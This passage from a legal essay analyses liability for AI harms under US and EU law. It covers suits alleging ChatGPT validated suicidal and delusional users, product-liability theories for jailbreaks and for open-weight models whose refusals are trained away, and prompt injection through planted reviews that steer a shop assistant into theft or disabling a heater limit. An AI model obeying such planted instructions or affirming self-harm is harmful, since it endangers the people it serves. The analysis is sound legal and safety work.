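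Two further suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks beforehand. Adams's estate sued in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in a federal one. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the second suit as a copy of the first (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). Judge Richard Seeborg refused in a procedural ruling on April 13, rejecting the company's argument that the two suits amounted to improper "forum shopping" (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

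On the family's account, ChatGPT agreed with what Soelberg believed without being tricked into it. If so, OpenAI cannot argue that a clever user defeated reasonable safeguards, and is left to argue that nobody could have expected the conversations to end in a killing. OpenAI can also ask the court to reduce or bar recovery by Soelberg's estate because he committed the crime, whereas Adams's estate represents a victim of it. Suits over suicide alone, such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, present a similar difficulty without a second victim.

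### Did the company aid and abet the crime?

The Tumbler Ridge victims and their families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. This charge is more serious than negligence and harder to prove.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is the leading modern authority. After a gunman from the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, recommended its posts through their algorithms, and did too little to remove them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a company aids and abets a wrong when it consciously takes part in it and tries to help it succeed, and that offering the same service to everyone while failing to keep terrorists out is not enough. The companies had no special connection to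 the nightclub attack.

In *Taamneh*, the Court interpreted a federal terrorism statute, so the decision does not directly control state-law claims. But the Court based its reasoning on general common-law principles, and state courts apply comparable ones. California law generally requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong and substantial assistance or encouragement.

Plaintiffs suing chatbot developers can distinguish *Taamneh* on the question of assistance. Twitter carried terrorists' posts, and its algorithms treated them like any other content. ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user, and if that answer improves a weapon, it is fairly natural to call it help. The Court also left some room for claims against a business that provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding an attack.

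Knowledge is harder to establish. The model produced its answers automatically, and no court has clearly accepted that a model's processing of a conversation counts as its developer's knowledge. OpenAI's staff did know something about Van Rootselaar in June 2025, but they responded by closing her account, which is hard to describe as trying to help the attack succeed. Their alleged decision not to call the police looks at worst like a failure to prevent a crime, which the Supreme Court found insufficient in *Taamneh*. The negligence claims are stronger because they require showing only that OpenAI should have done more.

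### Florida's two investigations

Florida has avoided some of these problems by making a different kind of claim. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, and failed to warn users that it could be dangerous. According to Bond, Florida was the first state to sue the company. A federal judge has since returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

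A consumer-protection claim is about what the company told its customers. If the marketing was misleading, it was misleading before any user committed a crime, so the state does not have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the crime. The focus on marketing also makes the claim a poor way to compensate people who were shot, because penalties go to the state and an order to change the advertising provides no compensation.

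Florida's attorney general is separately conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State shooting. Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it, but prosecutors must prove that they intended the crime to happen. A company can intend something only through its people, and nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen. Prosecutors might instead consider manslaughter by culpable negligence, which doesn't require an intent to kill. They would still have to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, a reckless disregard for human life, which goes well beyond the carelessness that is enough in a civil suit.

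## Is a model defective because its safeguards can be bypassed or removed?

An American court would not find a model defective merely because someone bypassed its safeguards. The victim normally has to show that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, usually by pointing to a safer design the developer could have used. If someone downloaded the model and removed the safeguards, the claim is even harder to win, because the developer can argue that another person made the version that caused the harm.

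Unlike negligence, which concerns how a company behaved, product liability concerns the thing it sold. This helps victims because they can sue every business that distributed the product, and some states make the manufacturer justify its design. But product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would probably not help the online shop's customer, who lost only money.

### Is a hosted model a product?

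People who use ChatGPT never receive a copy of the model. They access it through a website or app while it runs on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI can change it overnight. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI argues in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability.

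The usual reason for exempting services from strict liability fits chatbots badly. Courts did not want to impose it on doctors, accountants and architects for advice that depends on professional judgement. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a California court that defined a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance", and no human performs anything when ChatGPT answers a question. Sharkey would abandon the distinction between products and services and allow claims against any technology that exposes society to grave, widespread harm. On that view, the scale of AI is a reason to call it a product. A judge might reply that this is a good argument for a new statute but does little to define "product". The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would settle the question by statute.

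Courts disagree about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated some design features of social media platforms as products or parts of products. That same year a California state judge decided that such platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims against them continue. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, another California judge, McLaughlin (2023), found that the plaintiffs only had to allege at the outset that Uber's app was a product, and would have to prove it later.

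The leading decision on a generative chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the Florida case about a teenager's suicide. The judge accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Courts drew a similar line in older cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for the contents of an encyclopedia after readers relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms. An appeals court may never review *Garcia*, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits of this kind, as AI Productivity reported.

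Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a broader move towards judging software one feature at a time. A court following that approach can assess a single feature without deciding whether ChatGPT as a whole is a product. An age check or a mechanism that ends a dangerous conversation works much like the guard on a machine, while a harmful sentence is closer to an encyclopedia entry. This approach helps a plaintiff who claims that a safeguard was missing or too weak.

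### What makes a design defective?

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as when a bottle of cola explodes because of a hairline crack. A successful jailbreak rarely involves such a defect, since the user normally gets the same model as everyone else. The victim therefore has to argue that the design was defective or that the developer failed to give a necessary warning.

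Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test can work for an injured user but works badly for a stranger whom the user attacks. Ramakrishnan points to *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a company whose fertiliser had allegedly been used in the bomb. The court rejected their claim partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what he wants from it, so the same reasoning could defeat his victim's claim.

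Most courts judge designs mainly by weighing risks against benefits. The 1998 Restatement on product liability also generally requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk while keeping the useful features. Sharkey notes that courts have not widely adopted this stricter rule. In California, once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, she wins unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and how much more expensive and less useful that design would have been. These are much the same factors as in the Hand formula.

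A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the manufacturer knew about or could have discovered. A warning won't stop a manipulator, who wants the harm, but it may be useful to someone else, such as a hospital that would have kept an assistant away from its medication orders if it had known that the assistant sometimes obeys text in incoming email. The plaintiff then has to prove that the hospital would have followed the warning. This is hard to prove when no adequate warning was given, so many courts presume that people would have followed one.

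### A safer design does not have to be unbreakable

Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot with a well-known trick and uses its answers to injure someone. The victim says the developer should have installed a filter that its competitors already used. FAR.AI's comparison of leading models would be useful evidence for her. The developer replies that any design can be manipulated, and cites the AI Security Institute, which had broken every system it had tested by December 2025.

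The reply is accurate, but it answers a claim the victim does not need to make. Child-resistant packaging is a useful comparison. Under federal rules, a typical medicine bottle passes if at least 80% of the young children in a test still cannot open it after watching an adult do so, and at least 90% of older adults can. Regulators accept that some children will open the bottle. They also consider the burden on people with a good reason to open it, which is similar to the burden on chatbot users when a filter blocks harmless biology questions. No American regulator has set such percentages for chatbots, so a jury would have to decide how many jailbreaks make a model defective.

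In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision had driven a steering column into the driver's head. A federal appeals court held that General Motors had to take reasonable care to limit injuries from collisions, because collisions are a foreseeable part of driving. The court rejected the argument that car makers need not design for crashes because cars are not meant to crash, but it did not require an accident-proof car. Under this approach, a manufacturer is responsible for the extra injury that a better design would have prevented, even if somebody else caused the crash. By analogy, a developer that could not have stopped the first jailbreak might still be liable for failing to limit what the user could do over the following month.

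The plaintiff also has to show that the better design would have made a difference to her. Imagine a filter that stops 95% of jailbreak attempts, and a user who tries 20 times. If every attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

so the filter alone would probably not have stopped him. If the developer also locked the account after five blocked attempts, his chance would fall to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23. The plaintiff should therefore name the filter and the lock together as her safer design. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that he would simply open another account. Even so, they show why a plaintiff needs evidence of how a safeguard performs against someone who keeps trying.

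Some sensible precautions are not really part of a design. Ramakrishnan observes that developers find a model's weights through an automated search rather than choosing them one by one. If the developer tested the model too little before release, or employed too few people to review suspicious accounts, asking a jury to consider an "alternative design" may only confuse it. A separate program that watches for misuse may not be a component of anything the company sold. In such cases negligence is the more natural claim. It is also the better claim when no known design would make a useful model safe, but the developer gives it to a customer who is plainly unfit to have it. Courts rarely call a product defective when nobody can name a better version, unless it is very dangerous and has little social value.

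### When misuse is a defence

Manufacturers often answer a defect claim by arguing that the customer misused the product. In California, this is a complete defence only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, the claim can still succeed, but the jury can reduce the award to reflect the injured person's share of the fault.

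States differ on whether a product must be safe for people other than its intended users. In *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003), a two-year-old had started a fatal fire with a lighter that had no child-resistant feature. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected the strict-liability claim because its test at the time required a lighter to be safe only for its intended users, who did not include small children. It allowed the negligence claim because anyone could foresee that a child might play with a lighter.

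In a state with California's rule, the defence should fail for most jailbreaks, because developers' published tests show that they expect such attempts. A developer has a better argument when someone spends days inventing a technique that no specialist had considered. Forbidding the conduct in the terms of use does not make it unforeseeable, and if anything, a rule against asking for certain advice is evidence that the company expected people to ask.

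### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, mostly for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. It alleges that the model GPT-4o encouraged Adam's dependence on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him harmful information.

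The family's claims about the design are still allegations, but they are unusually specific about what OpenAI should have built. According to the complaint, ChatGPT used to refuse outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI instead told the model never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised the subject, while also telling it not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations", but it kept outright refusals for requests that infringed copyright. The family also says OpenAI's detection system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations, alerted his parents or required a referral to human help.

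If these allegations are true, OpenAI will struggle to argue that a safer design was not feasible, because it had already used one and was using similar technology elsewhere. It would have a stronger argument that the safer design could itself harm users, since a chatbot that stops responding when someone mentions suicide might leave that person more alone. The family can answer that OpenAI had options besides silence and an open-ended conversation. They cite a group of clinicians who recommended that ChatGPT tell such users it is not human and direct them to a crisis line or someone they trust.

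In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI claimed that Adam's injuries resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). OpenAI said its terms prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of truth. According to Ramakrishnan, the company also alleged that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness.

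On the facts the family pleads, foreseeability looks like the weakest part of this defence. OpenAI had built a system to detect messages about self-harm, so it must have expected to receive some. The family's main theory also does not depend on whether Adam tricked the model, because they object to how it was instructed to behave when a user in distress simply kept talking. If OpenAI proves that he disguised some requests, the family can argue that a careful designer would expect this of a teenager. Causation is likely to be harder for the family. A jury would have to decide what ChatGPT contributed to the death of someone who, on OpenAI's account, was already ill, and whether ending the conversations would have saved him.

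In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the case with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and the Raines had opposed it. At a hearing in July, lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. Judge Ethan Schulman then approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

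By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, and the San Francisco Focal still called it a central legal question whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families could gain a good deal before that question is answered. Chambers points out that a software company may have to hand over records of its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before trial, and that this is costly even for a defendant that eventually wins.

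### When someone removes the safeguards altogether

A jailbreak leaves the model as the developer made it. Someone who trains away the refusals of an open-weight model changes the product itself.

Product liability covers only commercial distribution, so the victim first has to show that the free download counts as commercial. Ramakrishnan thinks it might if the company gave the model away to promote its other business, but almost certainly wouldn't if the company had no commercial motive. He also warns against extending the rule to non-commercial releases. Everyone who distributes a defective product can be liable for it, so a hobbyist who put the model into a free app could then be liable too.

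Courts have long decided cases in which a customer removed a product's safety device. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to suit its production process, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen the change, because its customer had substantially modified a safe machine. On this reasoning, the developer of an open-weight model that adequately refuses harmful requests is not liable for the design of a copy that someone else has modified to stop refusing them.

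The same court later recognised two limits to that protection. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built it to be usable without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the dangers of a foreseeable modification even if it is not liable for the design. California protects manufacturers less, since it applies the same test to modification as to misuse, and a foreseeable modification is not a complete defence.

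*Lopez* poses a problem for developers that release open weights, because they often advertise that customers can retrain the model, and the technique used to teach it hospital vocabulary can also remove its refusals. A developer could reply that it built the model to be adapted, not to run without safeguards, much as a car maker expects owners to change the tyres but not to cut the brake lines.

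Many alterations are careless rather than malicious. Suppose a hospital licenses a model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. It trains the model further on old messages from its nurses and does not test the result, and the new version stops warning patients about a dangerous combination of drugs. Under the component-parts doctrine, a supplier whose part was sound when supplied is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product, unless it played a substantial role in integrating the part and this caused the defect. An injured patient therefore has a better claim against the hospital than against the developer. The developer would be more likely to be liable if it knew that routine retraining could weaken the model's safety and failed to say so, or if it helped the hospital retrain the model on the developer's own servers.

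Sharkey would hold the original developer responsible more often. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that manufacturers of ships' equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn people or build in safeguards once it learns that users are retraining the model to produce sexual images of children. That probably takes *DeVries* too far. The Court was applying maritime law, and it imposed the duty where the equipment required the dangerous part to work as intended. An image generator does not need abusive retraining to work as intended. A duty to warn would also do little to stop the people retraining the model, although it might lead hosting sites to take down the altered copies.

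### Should the releaser pay for foreseeable removal?

The case for liability is that developers know people will strip the safeguards, and only developers can act on this before release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model does once its refusals are gone, or decide not to publish the weights. The person who alters the model may also be impossible to find. Ramakrishnan points out that when criminals use an open-weight model in a cyberattack, victims will often be unable to prove which model it was, whereas the developer of a hosted model may have logs that prove it. Under the present rules, a company worried about lawsuits may therefore have a reason to publish the weights, even though doing so is riskier. He thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a court can ask whether the company had an adequate reason for choosing the riskier form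 of release.

On the other hand, liability for every altered copy would be very hard to limit. A developer could take every known precaution and still face claims for as long as people kept sharing the files. Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that a developer should be liable if it released a model without trying to prevent harmful output. He is much less sure that it should be liable when someone else removed the model's safeguards, because such claims might make open release unaffordable.

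That would have serious drawbacks. Outside researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, as in the experiments on how models confuse a stranger's text with a user's. Smaller companies can build on an open-weight model without depending on a competitor's prices or permission. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer. Even precautions taken before release can limit legitimate uses. Ramakrishnan observes that making an open-weight model useless for starting a pandemic would also make it less useful for legitimate biology.

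A plaintiff who relies on design defect would also struggle to identify a safer alternative design, because nobody has yet built a capable open-weight model whose safeguards reliably survive retraining. She would have to propose a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer would say that this is a different product, since people choose an open-weight model because they can download and adapt it. Her best argument is then that the developer was negligent in releasing the model. It should have tested the model with its refusals removed, and kept the weights private if the altered version gave criminals a dangerous ability they could not easily get elsewhere. If equally capable models were already freely available, she would find it difficult to show that the harm would not have happened without this release.

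## What does European Union law say?

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a defective AI system is strictly liable for injuries and property damage that the defect causes, even if a criminal exploited it. This rule comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). The directive settles several points that American courts still dispute, including whether a hosted model is a product. But it does not cover stolen money, so it would not help the online shop's customer.

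A directive obliges the EU's 27 member states to change their laws. Its articles are binding, while the recitals before them only help judges interpret the articles. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces one from 1985 and covers products that a business places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which left products released on that day outside both directives. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

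Products released earlier stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Replacing the model behind a chatbot with a much more capable one would probably count, but a minor repair probably would not.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

Article 4 defines software as a product, and recital 13 applies this whether people install the software or use it over the internet. OpenAI therefore could not avoid liability in Europe by calling ChatGPT a service.

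The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, which leaves room for an argument like the one in *Garcia*. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. An Austrian reader had followed a column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's dangerous advice is information too. The victim would reply that her claim is about the software that composed the advice.

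The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on somebody else's system. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for the agent's defects without proof of fault. The online shop may also count as a manufacturer, because it assembled the assistant and offers it to customers under its own name. The directive applies even though the assistant is free, because it covers anything a business supplies in the course of its commercial activity.

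The developer of the underlying model would then be the manufacturer of a component. An injured customer could sue both companies, and each would be liable for the whole amount (joint and several liability). If the developer is outside the EU, as most leading ones are, she could also sue its importer or any authorised representative it has in the EU. Article 15 prevents either company from limiting its liability to her in its terms of use.

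The developer has a possible defence under Article 11, which says that a component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the product that contains the component. The developer would therefore blame the way the shop set up the assistant. The shop has no equivalent defence, because it is liable for defective components that it chose to integrate.

### Defects, attackers and users

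Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A claimant doesn't have to propose a safer alternative design, though evidence of one would help her. In the United States, she often would have to propose one. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "the assistant may follow instructions in reviews" would not protect the shop.

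These rules suit prompt injection well. The customer who asks about a product is using the assistant as the shop intended, and the weakness that lets a stranger take control of it is a cybersecurity vulnerability, which can make a product defective according to Recital 32. The court would still have to decide how much resistance to attack the public may expect, given that no developer has eliminated prompt injection.

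Jailbreaks are harder to bring under these rules. If a user tricks a chatbot into helping him hurt someone, the developer can argue that this use was not reasonably foreseeable. Under recital 31, reasonably foreseeable use includes misuse only if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a child's behaviour or a lapse in concentration, and recital 46 refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The victim can respond that recital 46 explains a narrower rule about malfunctions, and that Article 7 requires the court to consider everything relevant. The victim may be right, but the recitals give the developer a better argument than it would have in California, where foreseeable misuse does not have to be lawful.

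Once the victim has proved a defect, the attacker's crime does little to help the manufacturer. Article 13 provides that a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A manufacturer could still argue that the crime was the only real cause, but would struggle to persuade a national court if the attacker did exactly what the vulnerability allowed. The result is similar to the modern American rule on superseding causes, except that the victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

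Under Article 13, however, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault. This matters when a user bypasses the safeguards and harms himself, or when a business owner is injured by his own software after ignoring a security update.

### Continuing control

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose only after they released the product. This defence fails for software that remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes any product the manufacturer can still update. Under Article 11, it also fails when the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety. Suppose a model resists every known attack at its release in January, and someone publishes an effective new one in March. A developer that runs the model on its own servers and has done nothing about the attack by September cannot avoid liability by showing that the model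 was safe in January.

Recital 51 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it supplies a security update that the product's owner fails to install. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone download it, so the rules on continuing control affect the developer much less.

A manufacturer can also rely on the state-of-the-art defence if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. It is not enough that the company itself was unaware of the defect. This defence looks weak against prompt injection, which specialists have described in detail for years. David C's warning that the problem may never be completely solved would not help the manufacturer, because the test is whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be repaired. The defence is more plausible for a new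 kind of jailbreak. But if the developer still controls the model, the relevant period continues after release, and the defence will probably lapse once the technique becomes known.

Member states can keep existing national rules that exclude this defence. According to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, Finland is doing so, while most of the other national drafts retain the defence.

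### Stolen money and a burnt kitchen

The directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination. The shop's customer lost $100,000 from her account, but nobody damaged or destroyed anything she owned, so she cannot recover it under the directive. The shop could not recover its own losses either, because only human beings can claim. They cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work, or for data they use for work at all.

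ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would have to bear any losses resulting from giving an AI agent their login details.

In Europe, the customer's bank may also have to refund payments she did not authorise. She could also sue the shop under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which requires businesses to secure personal data and allows compensation for financial loss. After hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate and could not escape liability merely because criminals had caused the leak. A claim against the developer would be harder unless the developer had handled her data on the shop's behalf.

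Victims may also be able to claim under national negligence law, which varies between member states. The French civil code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, including financial loss. Germany's main provision protects listed interests such as health and property, so a claim for purely financial loss usually needs another legal basis.

The directive is much more useful if the shop sells smart heaters that its assistant can adjust in customers' homes. If a planted review makes the assistant disable a heater's temperature limit, a fire could do €100,000 of damage to a customer's kitchen. She could then claim the full amount from the shop or the developer if she proved that its product was defective and that the defect caused the fire. In the United States, she would first have to argue that the assistant is a product, and then probably argue over what a safer design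 would have looked like. In some states, the court might also assign part of the loss to the attacker, whom she may never find.

If the assistant had deleted her family photographs, she could recover the cost of restoring them, though probably nothing if a free backup was available. If it had sent them to a stranger, she would have to rely on privacy law, because leaking the photographs does not destroy them.

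### How the claimant gets evidence

Someone suing over a kitchen fire knows very little about the assistant's system prompt or permissions. Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical material understandably, and according to recital 42, the defendant may have to compile new documents to do so.

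The directive's disclosure rule matters mainly in countries that had little disclosure before, since American claimants can usually demand far more from the other side before trial. The directive does not regulate disclosure by anyone who is not a party to the case, so a customer who sues only the shop may be unable to use this rule to get the developer's records. This is a good reason to sue both.

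Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but requires the court to presume certain facts in her favour, unless the defendant disproves them:

- The product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- A proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.
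- Either of these facts, or both, if proof would be excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely.

The last presumption could have the greatest effect on AI cases. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant can show that proof would be too difficult without explaining how the system works. In the heater case, the claimant might show that the planted review was online, that the assistant read it and that the limit changed a moment later. That could be enough to show that a defect is likely, and the companies would then have to prove otherwise.

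The claimant still needs some records to show this. The disclosure rule covers only evidence the defendant has, so a company that routinely deleted its logs has none to disclose. The court would presume a defect if the law required the product to keep logs and it could not, but the law does not yet require this of most AI systems.

### Open-source and altered models

Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university laboratory that publishes a model for research would normally qualify. A company that charges for a model, or asks for personal data in return, would not, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. The directive is less clear about a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its other services, but its broad definition of commercial supply suggests that it would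 apply. Many open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, so they may not count as open-source software.

When a business builds a non-commercial model into its product, recital 15 makes the business, not the original developer, liable for the model's defects. The online shop could save money by using a free model from a university, but the developer would then not share the cost of a customer's claim.

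A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part they did not modify. This rule would cover a company that removes a model's refusals and sells the result, but not a hobbyist who posts the modified model for free.

The definition of a substantial modification creates a problem for developers of open-weight models. Unless other product-safety rules set a threshold, a change is substantial only if it increases or alters the danger and the manufacturer did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment. A responsible developer will have foreseen that people would train the model to stop refusing requests. Read literally, the definition might therefore not make those people manufacturers, which legislators are very unlikely to have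 intended.

The definition of control raises a similar difficulty, because it includes modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Victims could argue that a licence allowing anyone to retrain a model authorises the removal of its safeguards. A developer whose licence expressly forbids this has a stronger defence. It can also argue that the model became defective only when someone else altered it.

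### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Authorities can fine companies that break it, but it does not itself entitle victims to compensation.

The AI Act's strictest security rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that serve as safety components in medical devices. Article 9 requires developers to assess and manage the risks of a system's intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the system's purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, and does not say that the behaviour must be lawful. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour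 by exploiting vulnerabilities, including through data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. This wording easily covers prompt injection, although the article does not name it.

Companies were supposed to follow these rules from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

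| Date of application | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on certain systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

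High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a breach could considerably help an injured person's claim. If a hospital's AI system lacked the protection Article 15 requires and an attacker used that weakness to injure a patient, the court would presume that the system was defective. The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so the court would presume the same of a system that could not keep logs. However, an ordinary shopping assistant is not high-risk. The rules for the most capable models mainly address large-scale dangers, and a court may decide they were not meant to prevent a single theft or fire.

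These rules also rarely apply to someone who alters a model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites European Commission guidelines under which a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider (the Act's term for a developer) once the modification uses roughly one third of the computing power used for the original training. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

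The ban on systems that generate intimate images comes closest to a legal standard for safeguards. It applies if a system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Developers must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that they observe or others report. Recital 12 lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible measures, which should withstand foreseeable attempts at circumvention. Corrective measures may depend on how the developer released the system, including whether it is open source.

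A developer is therefore not automatically in breach when someone jailbreaks its model, but it probably would be if a well-known method kept working. The victim of such an image could use the breach to support a product claim only if she suffered medically recognised psychological harm, because the product directive does not compensate for the invasion of privacy itself.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

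In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

The proposal would have given claimants access to documentation about high-risk systems. The AI Act requires companies to keep such documentation but, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out, gives access only to public authorities. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes the other main element, a presumption of causation. The claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a relevant legal duty, that the breach probably influenced what the AI system did or failed to do, and that the system's conduct led to the damage. The court would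 then have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's conduct.

The proposal would have supported national negligence claims, so it could have helped companies as well as individuals, including those with purely financial losses. It would not have created a right to recover those losses where national law had none, so the shop's customer might have benefited in France but gained little in Germany. The right to documentation would not have helped her in either country, because the assistant is not a high-risk system. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would also have applied only if the court found that causation would be excessively difficult to prove.

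Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the idea. In an October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### How far the member states have got

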